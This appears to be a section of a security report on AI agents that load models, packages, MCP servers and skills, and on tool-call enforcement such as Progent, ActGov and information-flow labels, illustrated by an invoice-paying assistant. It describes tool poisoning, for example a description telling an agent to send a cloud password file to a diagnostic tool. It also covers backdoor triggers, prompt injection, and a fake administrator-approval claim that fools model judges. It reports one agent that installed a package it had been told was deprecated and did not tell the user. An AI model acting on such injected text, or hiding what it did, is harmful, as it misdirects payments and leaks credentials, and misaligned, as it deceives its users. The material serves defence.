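If the company rents a model through an online service instead, it can't inspect the weights or compute their digest. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or a heavily quantized copy under the advertised name. The company can still send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, then test whether the two sets of answers plausibly come from the same distribution. The reference could be published weights on a machine the company controls or, for a closed model, the developer's official service.

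*Model Equality Testing* (2024) formalized this approach and tried out candidate tests on a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions. The number of queries depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives these sample sizes:

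| What the service does | Share of "yes" answers | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses a very different model | 90% | About 30 |
| Always uses a slightly different model | 50% | About 385 |
| Uses the very different model for 10% of requests | 63% | About 4,100 |

These numbers only illustrate the pattern, because tests that compare whole answers over many prompts use more information than a single yes-or-no question. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, so occasional substitution takes many queries to detect.

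*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed detectably from the official models' answers. A separate fingerprinting method gave broadly consistent results.

A detected difference could come from quantization or a hidden system prompt rather than fraud, and a user who runs 20 such tests on an honest service should expect about one false alarm. A dishonest provider could pass by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the real model, and a backdoored copy would pass if it answered ordinary prompts the same way as the original. Hardware attestation could address substitution more directly, if the provider offered it.

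### What a clean result is worth

Testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and a trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. The experiments above used a date and a type of file path. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, or when several small strings appear at different points in a conversation. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, uses the position of tokens as the trigger, without changing the text.

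Clean test results support a claim only about inputs like those tested. If the assistant handles 3,000 randomly chosen past invoices without a bad payment, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar invoices is below about 0.1%. An attacker's email won't be a random draw from past invoices, so this bound doesn't apply to emails that contain the trigger.

A clean scan is worth more if the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor an attacker would use. Let b be the chance that the model had a backdoor before the scan, h the scanner's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. After a clean scan, the chance is

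b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If b is 1%, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 0.12%, assuming the hit rate of 36 in 41 and no false alarms. The real value of b is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no publicly documented, confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model, but tests this limited could have missed some. The hit rate also comes from backdoors that researchers planted without trying to defeat the scanner. If an attacker picks a trigger that the scanner can't detect, h is zero and a clean scan leaves the chance at 1%.

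## Checking the packages, tool servers and skills an agent loads

Even with a clean model, the invoice assistant could pay the wrong account because of something else it loads. A software framework runs the agent's loop, and an MCP server provides the tools for email and payments. The company might also add a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. Only some of the checks on model files also work for these parts.

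### How these parts differ from a model file

A package can run code before anyone uses it. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that each release installed a file that Python runs every time it starts. The code could therefore steal cloud credentials even if no program on the machine ever used the framework. The framework kept working normally.

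An MCP server can be local or remote. A local server is a program that the company downloads and the host application starts on the company's machine. To set one up, a user gives the host a command to run. OX Security found that some applications would run any command entered this way, and according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the command ran even if no server started. Anthropic, which maintains the protocol, did not consider this a vulnerability because the user has to approve the change. That is reasonable if users understand what they are approving, but many will paste a setup command from a stranger's web page without reading it.

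A remote server runs on someone else's machine. The company exchanges messages with it but never downloads its code, so the operator can change that code at any time without the company noticing.

Both kinds of server supply tool descriptions, which enter the agent's context. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a description. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a description that tells the agent to "verify permissions" by reading a file of cloud passwords and sending it to a diagnostic tool. The agent may take this for a normal requirement of the tool. A description can also affect tools from other servers. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a malicious tool whose description claims that every call must go through it first, and another that copies a legitimate tool's name so that the agent calls the wrong one.

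A 2025 benchmark called MCPTox measured how often this works. According to AI Central's *The Model Context Problem*, researchers wrote 1,312 malicious test cases around 45 real servers and tried them on 20 agents. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases on o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. More capable models tended to be more susceptible because they followed instructions better. Developers have since replaced these models, so the result shows that text in a description can steer an agent, but not how often it would steer a current one.

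Skills rely on text even more. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarizes a comparison of skills and tool calls by Noma Security, another vendor. A company can log a tool call's arguments and results, but a skill's effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list in advance everything the skill might make the agent do.

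The table shows how far five checks go for parts the company holds and for servers it only connects to.

| Check | Package, local server or skill | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher | Can link the files to an account or a build job | Can show who controls the web address, but not what code runs there |
| Fix the version by digest | Blocks unreviewed changes, if it covers every dependency | Impossible, because the company has no files to compute a digest from |
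| Scan code and descriptions | Covers both | Covers only the descriptions |
| Compare descriptions with the approved ones | Useful if a local server fetches its descriptions from elsewhere | Catches changed text, but not changed code |
| Ask again after a change | A person can review the new code and text | A person can review only the new text |

### Confirming the publisher

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and PyPI both support provenance records signed through Sigstore, so the company can reject a release built outside the publisher's usual platform. But a release with a valid record can still be malicious. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one that had valid npm provenance but stole cloud credentials and published copies of itself in other packages.

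The publishing system can have flaws too. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in how npm confirms who may publish a package. Attackers also sometimes compromise a legitimate publisher's packages, as happened in September 2026 to MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that MemTensor's PyPI package and its plugin for the agent OpenClaw both installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

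The company also has to request the right package from the right place. Suppose it keeps a private package called `invoice-tools`, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry. An installer that searches both places may choose the attacker's package. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that a researcher demonstrated this attack, called dependency confusion, against more than 30 organizations, including Apple and PayPal. The paper proposes that each registry sign what it distributes and that installers reject packages from the wrong registry. This would not stop an attacker who registers a lookalike name, an attack the paper leaves out of scope.

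A listing in an MCP marketplace is weak evidence about a server's publisher. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. Checking a remote server's web address also has limits, because the domain can change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes an OX study of three public registries in which over 2% of 5,095 server hostnames no longer led anywhere, and some of the domains were for sale. A buyer could get a valid web certificate for the address and impersonate the old server to any agent still configured to use it.

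### Package names that agents invent or remember

When a coding agent installs software, it may choose the package name itself. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for an agent to request it. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) describes this attack, known as slopsquatting, but does not estimate how often agents request packages that do not exist.

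A related mistake is to choose a package that exists but that its maintainers have abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs' review of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. The user had asked for the package by name in only 2% of these sessions. In the other 98%, the agent had apparently supplied the name from its training data. Because Glow Labs looked only at sessions involving a deprecated server, these percentages don't measure how often agents choose one.

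The deprecated packages were downloaded more than 17.3 million times between July 2025 and the study. One of them, which lets an agent control a web browser, had a flaw that allowed a prompt injection to run any command on the machine. Its maintainers had archived the project in May 2025 and said they would not fix the flaw.

Telling the agent to look up a package first may not help. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. A control outside the agent is more dependable. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing only from an internal mirror of approved versions. An invented package name would not be on the mirror, so the installation would fail unless the installer then tried the public registry.

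### Fixing the version, including everything underneath

Pinning agent-framework to version 1.26.0, which was clean, would have protected users from the malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. A list of known-bad versions would have been slower to help, because the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after PyPI had quarantined 1.26.1.

But pinning a package doesn't necessarily pin the packages it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server in a lab at Corelight, a network security company. The configuration specified an exact release and never changed, yet over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one for cryptography. The launcher didn't use the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every dependency, and instead fetched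 current versions from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample was not random, but it included servers that vendors offer to customers.

The remedy worked in a small trial. Corelight installed five servers from lock files with digests, turned off update checks and started the installed copies directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, none of their package lists changed. But frozen software also stops receiving security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Somebody has to watch for vulnerabilities and approve updates, and a small company may find this harder than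 pinning.

Pinning a component to a version works only if the software that installs it enforces the pin. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that they had received it, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. AIR Security sells its own plugin marketplace, but says that no marketplace can completely fix the problem and that users have to update their agents.

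### What OX Security's figures say about pinning

Pinning keeps the company on the version it reviewed, so it doesn't help if that version was already malicious. OX Security's *Plug and Pray* report suggests that this is common among malicious MCP servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX analyzed 542,207 open-source components across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. The article gives a clear base for only some of its percentages.

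| Finding | Figure | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| MCP servers with code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| The same two findings for skills | 26% and 0% | Probably flagged skills |
| MCP servers with a source owner that OX could find | 70% | Not specified |
| MCP servers on infrastructure the publisher controls | 67% | Not specified |
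| MCP servers that were malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | Not specified |

The 82% is probably a share of the servers that OX judged malicious, since a share of all MCP servers would mean that most of them are malicious. If so, the other 18% had an earlier version that looked clean, and a company could have stayed safe by pinning it. The 82% had no clean version on record to pin or to compare with later ones. Some of them may still have started clean, because the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published.

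The figure also counts servers, not the companies that use them. Agent-framework had 192,534 downloads a month, so its two bad releases could have reached more companies than hundreds of malicious servers that nobody installed. Pinning could also help with skills. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described research by Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

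The other two figures with unspecified bases are harder to use. OX Security (2026) found a source owner for 93% of npm packages, against 70% of MCP servers. If the 70% covers only flagged servers, it is weak evidence about ordinary ones. The 67% is more troubling for the invoice company, whatever its base, because nobody outside can verify the code on a server that its publisher runs. OX sells a platform that tracks agents' MCP connections and enforces policy on them, so it has an interest in showing that older checks are inadequate. The figures may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to want the missing bases before relying on them.

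### Scanning code and descriptions

If the first version may be malicious, the company has to examine it before approving it. For a package or local server, a scanner can check the code and the tool descriptions. Microsoft says its Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, scans each description for hidden instructions and lookalike names before it reaches the model. A scanner can also check a remote server's descriptions, since the server has to send them to the client.

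A scanner will have trouble catching harmful text that contains no suspicious instruction. For example, a payment tool's description might state that the account field takes the account number printed in the supplier's email. This looks like ordinary documentation, but it would let anyone who can send a convincing email choose where the money goes. An employee who knows that the number should come from the company's records could spot the problem, so the company should have someone in accounts read the payment tools' descriptions, which are short.

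*Technical Report* (2026) examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of them. It confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, which means at most 1.9% of the skills contained one. Snyk, a security vendor that reports the same 13.4%, counts exposed passwords and keys as critical issues along with malware, so many of the flagged skills may be the result of carelessness rather than malice. At least eight of the confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub, a public skill site, when the report came out.

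False alarms could be much more common in larger scans. The blog hackernoobtips, summarizing a study of 98,380 skills, reports that static scanning alone (reading a skill without running it) has a precision below 1.1%, which would mean at least 90 false alarms for every malicious skill found. The figure is secondhand but plausible when malicious skills are rare. The blog lists typical warning signs that a person can also look for, such as orders to hide something from the user or to act without permission.

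Scanners also miss malicious skills. In a campaign called TrojanPony, attackers copied well-known skills and plugins, added words such as "improved", and included a program that steals passwords on Windows. The copies mostly did what users expected. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that AIR Security counted 487 public repositories containing the malware on 26 November 2026, hundreds of them copies of skills. One infected skill was still in a public directory, where three automated security services had passed it. The malware started through a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file placed beside it.

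### Comparing descriptions and asking again

A server that passed review can change its descriptions later, which security researchers call a rug pull. The host application can catch this with the same kind of digest that protects a model file:

1. When someone approves a server, the host saves the name, description and argument schema of each tool in a fixed layout and computes a digest.
2. Each time it fetches the list of tools, it computes the digest again before passing anything to the model.
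3. If the digests match, the agent gets the tools.
4. If they differ, the host withholds the changed tools and shows a person the old and new text side by side.

The company would have to choose a host that does this or add the check itself. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the July 2026 revision of the protocol leaves more of the enforcement to the people who build and run the systems at each end. The comparison takes almost no computing power, but even a corrected typo triggers a review. If the host shows only a message that a tool has changed and an "Approve" button, employees will probably approve the change without knowing what it is.

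Approving a tool can also allow later uses that the user never reviewed. OX Security tested Claude Code with an older model, Haiku 3.5, and a malicious server that first requested a harmless file. After the user chose "always allow", the server requested a file of secrets and received it without another prompt, even though no description had changed. Anthropic replied that the option works as documented. Blocking the second request requires a rule about which files the tool may read.

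For a remote server, matching descriptions show only that the text is the same. The operator could still misdirect payments or put new instructions in the server's results, which the comparison doesn't cover. The invoice company could instead run the payment server on its own machine, from files it has reviewed and pinned along with all their dependencies. That is a lot of work for a tool that looks up exchange rates, but probably worth it for one that can move money.

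## Deciding whether a tool call may run

A company that runs its own payment server controls the server's code, but it still has to control which calls the agent makes to it. An enforcement point between the agent and the server can read the tool's name and arguments, the user's identity, and the calls the agent has already made. It then allows the call, denies it, or refers it to a person.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains why tool calls are a good place for this check. A tool call has a fixed structure, so ordinary code can compare it with written rules and reach the same answer every time. An agent's reasoning is less suitable because it is free text that can change from run to run, and hostile content can steer it.

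### What the enforcement point needs

An enforcement point protects the company only if every call passes through it, the model can't change it, and it decides before the call has any effect.

Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation. It is hard to meet with agents because a single action may trigger effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, but then it misses any tools built into the agent. The tool-call firewall AEGIS (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) intercepts calls inside the programming library the agent uses, so a program that contacts the payment server without that library avoids the check.

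The second condition covers the policy as well as the software. If the agent can edit the rules file, an email can contain instructions to change the rules and then make the payment. The third condition rules out products that only record calls. AEGIS suspends the agent until there is a decision, which can take up to five minutes if a person has to review the call.

The rules should follow the principle of least privilege by granting only the permissions a task requires. Popa (2026), in *AI Security Lecture 4*, gives the example of an agent that summarizes new email whenever its user logs in. It doesn't need a payment tool, and with that tool switched off, a hostile email demanding $1,000 can't make it pay. The invoice assistant does need its payment tool, so the company has to restrict the tool's arguments instead. According to Zhou and Zhang, the Model Context Protocol's authorization standard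 covers authentication and broad permissions. These could determine whether the assistant may use the payment server, but not which accounts it may pay.

### A policy for the invoice assistant

This short policy uses a simplified form of Progent's notation:

```
allow   read_email
allow   find_invoice
allow   make_payment  when account in known_payees and amount <= 10000
forbid  make_payment  when account in known_payees and amount > 10000,
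        fallback: ask an employee
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the policy doesn't need a rule against unknown accounts. The accounts department maintains the list of known payees, and nothing in an email can add to it.

| Proposed payment | What led to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 euros to the account on file | Invoice 4471 | Allow |
| 8,200 euros to a new account | An email claims the supplier has changed banks | Deny |
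| 9,800 euros to the account on file | An email claims invoice 4471 comes to 9,800 euros | Allow |

The third payment is 1,600 euros too high. It passes because the payee is known and the amount is under the limit. The company could add a rule that the amount must equal the one `find_invoice` returned, but then the enforcement point has to store that result. Even with this rule, the assistant could pay the invoice twice unless the enforcement point also records paid invoices.

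Rules of this kind cover only harms that somebody anticipated. Popa lists attacks that stay within the allowed policy as a basic limitation of the approach. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

### Who writes the policy

A developer can write the rules by hand if the agent always does the same job, as the invoice assistant more or less does. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that this is error-prone even with tools that check the rules for mistakes. Writing rules by hand also becomes impractical for a general assistant, whose next request could involve any of its tools.

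A model can instead write a policy for each request. But a model that has already read a hostile email may grant the permissions the attacker wants. Popa's solution is to have one model write the policy from the user's request without ever reading untrusted content, while a second model reads the emails and works under that policy. Conseca, a research prototype for computer-use agents, follows this approach. Slides published by SIGOPS show Google's Gemini writing Conseca's policies from the tools' documentation and from trusted context such as email addresses and file names. A simple program then enforces the policy by matching patterns in each tool call's arguments. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the design is now part of Google Cloud's platform for business agents.

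Even an uncompromised model can write a policy that is too loose. In another of Popa's examples, a user asks for the best burger under $20. A policy that only allows the payment tool would let the agent buy a $100 burger from an attacker, so the policy also has to include the price limit.

The third possible author is an administrator, whose rules apply to every task. Progent lets an organization place such rules above the ones a model writes, so the model's policy can't permit anything the administrator has forbidden. This would suit the invoice company, where the administrator could set the payee rule and the 10,000-euro limit, and a model could restrict each request further.

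### How Progent updates its rules

An agent often finds out what a task requires only after it has started, so a fixed policy may block legitimate steps. Progent therefore lets a language model revise the policy along the way:

1. The model writes a first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content.
2. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the forbid rules and then the allow rules. If it blocks the call, it normally returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.
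3. After each call, the model decides whether the policy may need changing. It doesn't see the result of the call at this point, because the result could contain hostile text.
4. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the new policy with the old one.

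Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows anything the old one blocked. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if an email completely deceives the model that writes the updates.

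The guarantee limits permissions but doesn't ensure that the policy is correct. Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to 10,000 euros, and the model believes the email that claims 9,800. The model might narrow the policy to exactly 9,800 euros, and the solver would accept the change because the old policy already allowed that amount. If the invoice record then shows 8,200 euros, correcting the policy counts as an expansion and needs approval, even though the change to the wrong amount did not.

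*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that updates written by a model depend on careful prompting, and suggests that a separate, isolated model should evaluate them. The solver partly answers this objection, since a manipulated update can't add permissions on its own, but a person could still approve it.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks that plant attacks in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the attack success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks either way. In these tests, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. With only the initial policy and no updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

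The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would refuse unrestricted payments and reject any malicious address, so this result shows what a very attentive reviewer could achieve.

Expansions made up 6% of updates. If each task involves five updates and expansions are independent, about 27% of tasks would interrupt somebody (1 − 0.94⁵).

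Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. They also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the listings could simply change them. That reasoning is fair, but it also applies to the supplier who inflates an invoice, and the 1.0% excludes such attacks.

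### ActGov and the cost of unfamiliar tasks

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose policies are complete before deployment. A model drafts the rules from tool specifications, examples of ordinary tasks, and past successful attacks, and an administrator reviews the draft. The rules use a fixed set of fields rather than raw text. These fields record, for example, whether a tool sends data outside the company or whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

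Because the fields have a limited number of possible values, an SMT solver can search all combinations for a mistake. It looks for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v)

The solver searches for a situation in which the policy produces a decision that breaks a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If it shows that none exists, the policy meets the requirements for every combination of field values. But a language model fills in some of those fields when the agent runs. If it wrongly records that an account number came from the company's records, even a policy that meets the requirements will make the wrong decision.

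The developers compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of less predictable tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions in outside content. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent.

| Defense | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
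| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, with policies from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The tasks-completed columns count runs without an attack. Progent did slightly better than ActGov on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and far worse on AgentDyn's. Security on AgentDyn was nearly the same, with roughly two successful attacks out of 280 for one system and four for the other, so the two differ there almost entirely in how much useful work they permit.

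ActGov's result benefited from policies that GPT-5.5 had refined over ten rounds, with human review, using half of the benchmark's attack cases. Each case pairs an ordinary task with an attack, so some of the same ordinary tasks may have appeared in both halves. When models drafted policies with less training data and no human review, agents completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks under DeepSeek-v4-pro's policies and about 30% under those from each of two other models.

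The bottom row is the most useful for anyone considering buying a ready-made policy. On unfamiliar tasks, ActGov blocked all the attacks but also most of the legitimate work. The invoice company's narrow set of tasks helps here, because the company can test a policy on last month's invoices before relying on it.

### Mandatory access control

Computer systems that handle secrets often use mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and programs can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. The paper's system, SEAgent, attaches fixed security labels to each agent, tool and database. It records their interactions as a graph, and its rules specify which paths through it to allow, block or refer to the user.

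This lets a rule cover a sequence of calls, including calls by several agents. The invoice company could label its mailbox untrusted and its payment tool sensitive, then require approval for any path from one to the other. But every ordinary emailed invoice follows that path, so the rule would trigger constant approval requests. Avoiding them would require tracking which data reached the payment, not just which tools the agent used.

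Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded and that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But they measured protection and task success on different benchmarks, so the results don't show how the two trade off on the same tasks. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy, which leaves out the malicious servers that OX Security found.

### What rules can enforce in principle

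In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies an enforcement point can guarantee if it must decide each call immediately, can't undo a call once it has run, and must never block an agent that is following the policy. It can guarantee a policy only if every violation happens at a definite step and it can store the information needed to recognize that step.

A daily limit for each supplier meets these conditions. The enforcement point keeps a running total for each supplier and day, and allows a new payment only if

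already spent + new payment ≤ limit

With a limit of 10,000 euros, the first payment of 8,200 passes, and a duplicate fails because the total would reach 16,400. The date has to come from a trusted clock. This kind of check can also enforce a rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws its access.

An enforcement point that must allow or block each tool call immediately can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes the payment, nobody can know whether the confirmation will come. Allowing the payment risks a violation that can't be undone, while blocking it may stop an agent that would have complied. A monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived.

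Ray also shows that a policy language can be too powerful to check. A company might want a program that warns it when a policy can never block anything. No program can do this for every policy if the language allows two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The problem becomes solvable if counters can only increase and policies compare them only with fixed numbers. This simpler language can still express spending caps and withdrawn access, so the invoice company gives up little by using it.

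### What an enforcement point can miss

These guarantees hold only if the enforcement point has correct facts. It can check whether an account is on the list, but not whether the supplier delivered the paper. Other facts change after the check. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while someone withdraws the approval for it. They also describe operations whose outcome is unclear because the acknowledgement never arrived. If the invoice assistant retried such a payment, the supplier might be paid twice.

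Permissions that look safe separately can also cause harm in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this. Suppose the company has a second agent that keeps supplier records up to date. An attacker's email gets it to change the paper supplier's account number, and the invoice assistant then pays the account on file, as its policy permits.

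Parisel proposes drawing a graph of which agents can influence one another, for example because one writes to a record that another reads, and examining the combined powers of connected agents. A connection shows only that influence is possible. Parisel illustrates the method on a representative company but doesn't measure whether it prevents attacks. Still, even a rough graph sketched on paper would show the invoice company why an agent that reads email shouldn't be able to edit bank details.

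### Using a model as the judge

Some rules require judgment because no simple comparison can determine whether an email contains private information or whether a payment fits what the user wanted. A company can use a second model to judge each proposed call. Popa notes that such a judge can read everything the agent reads, so it may catch attacks that a fixed policy permits. It may also recognize when the agent needs an unexpected tool. But the judge reads the same hostile email as the agent, so the email can influence it too.

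Ray tested small judges on a 7-billion-parameter agent, running it through 949 test episodes under each condition.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking 78% of proposed calls. Blocking the same share at random would let through roughly 10 of the 45 attacks if each needed one call, and roughly two if each needed two, so the result is weak evidence that the judge recognized attacks. The larger judge blocked far fewer calls, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

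Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. When Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. A company therefore has to run the agent again with the judge in place to measure the judge's effect, rather than apply the judge to old logs.

In a separate test, Ray gave 23 judges 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attack goals. Given a random pair with one of each, the judges rated the attack as more suspicious between 66% and 86% of the time. Ray then set each judge's threshold with a statistical method meant to limit missed attacks. With a target of at most 10% missed, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything. This is at least partly due to the small sample, because Ray set each threshold with half of the attacks, 17 or 18, and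 the method needs at least 19 to support a 5% target without blocking everything.

Attackers can also influence the judges directly. When Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

These models were small, and size may matter a great deal. Ray gave three models pairs of identical tool calls, one following an instruction from the user and the other an instruction in a tool's output. A model with 3 billion parameters rated the second call as more suspicious 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while a model with 7 billion did so 97% of the time. A current frontier model might be a much better judge, but the company would have to test it on its own invoices, including some with false claims of approval.

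### Speed and false blocks

Checking written rules takes very little time. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local machine, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of the calls. Yuan and colleagues put a typical language model response at one to 30 seconds, so users would not notice the check. Model judges and Progent's updates are slower because each needs at least one more model response.

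AEGIS extracts all the text from a call's arguments, looks for 22 patterns associated with attacks such as database tampering and access to password files, and then applies the company's own policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test. The developers selected those attacks from known techniques, and even a random sample of 48 real attacks with no misses would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

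The firewall also blocked six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack, and Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the tools concerned. Each invoice takes three calls, so at the same rate about 3.6% of invoices would have a call wrongly blocked. The invoice assistant's rate could be much lower, because its calls contain account numbers and amounts instead of database queries. But for the same reason, a payment to a stranger's account might not match any of the 22 patterns, so the company would still have to write the payee rule itself.

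## Tracking where data came from before it reaches a tool

The payee rule works because the company can list in advance which accounts it pays. It can't list every correct amount, and a company that often takes on new suppliers would struggle to keep its list of accounts complete. Information-flow control instead checks where each value in a tool call came from. Software labels data as it enters the system, keeps the labels attached as the agent works, and compares them with the tool's requirements before a call runs. The enforcement point can then refuse an account number because it came from an email, without a list of good account numbers.

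### The label rules

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) if the data came only from sources the company relies on, and U (untrusted) if an outsider could have written any of it. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

When software or a model combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels, the integrity rule is

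T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

and the rule for readers is

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the inputs may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the assistant has read both, only Alex may read what it writes ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could reply to him.

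A tool's result inherits the labels of everything that went into it:

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ label(stored data the tool read)

The label of the call describes the decision to make it. That label is U if the model had untrusted text in its context when it proposed the call. Before the call runs, the enforcement point applies the requirement that fits the tool:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, needs label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T.
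- A message needs recipients ⊆ readers(content), meaning that everyone who will receive it may read what it contains.

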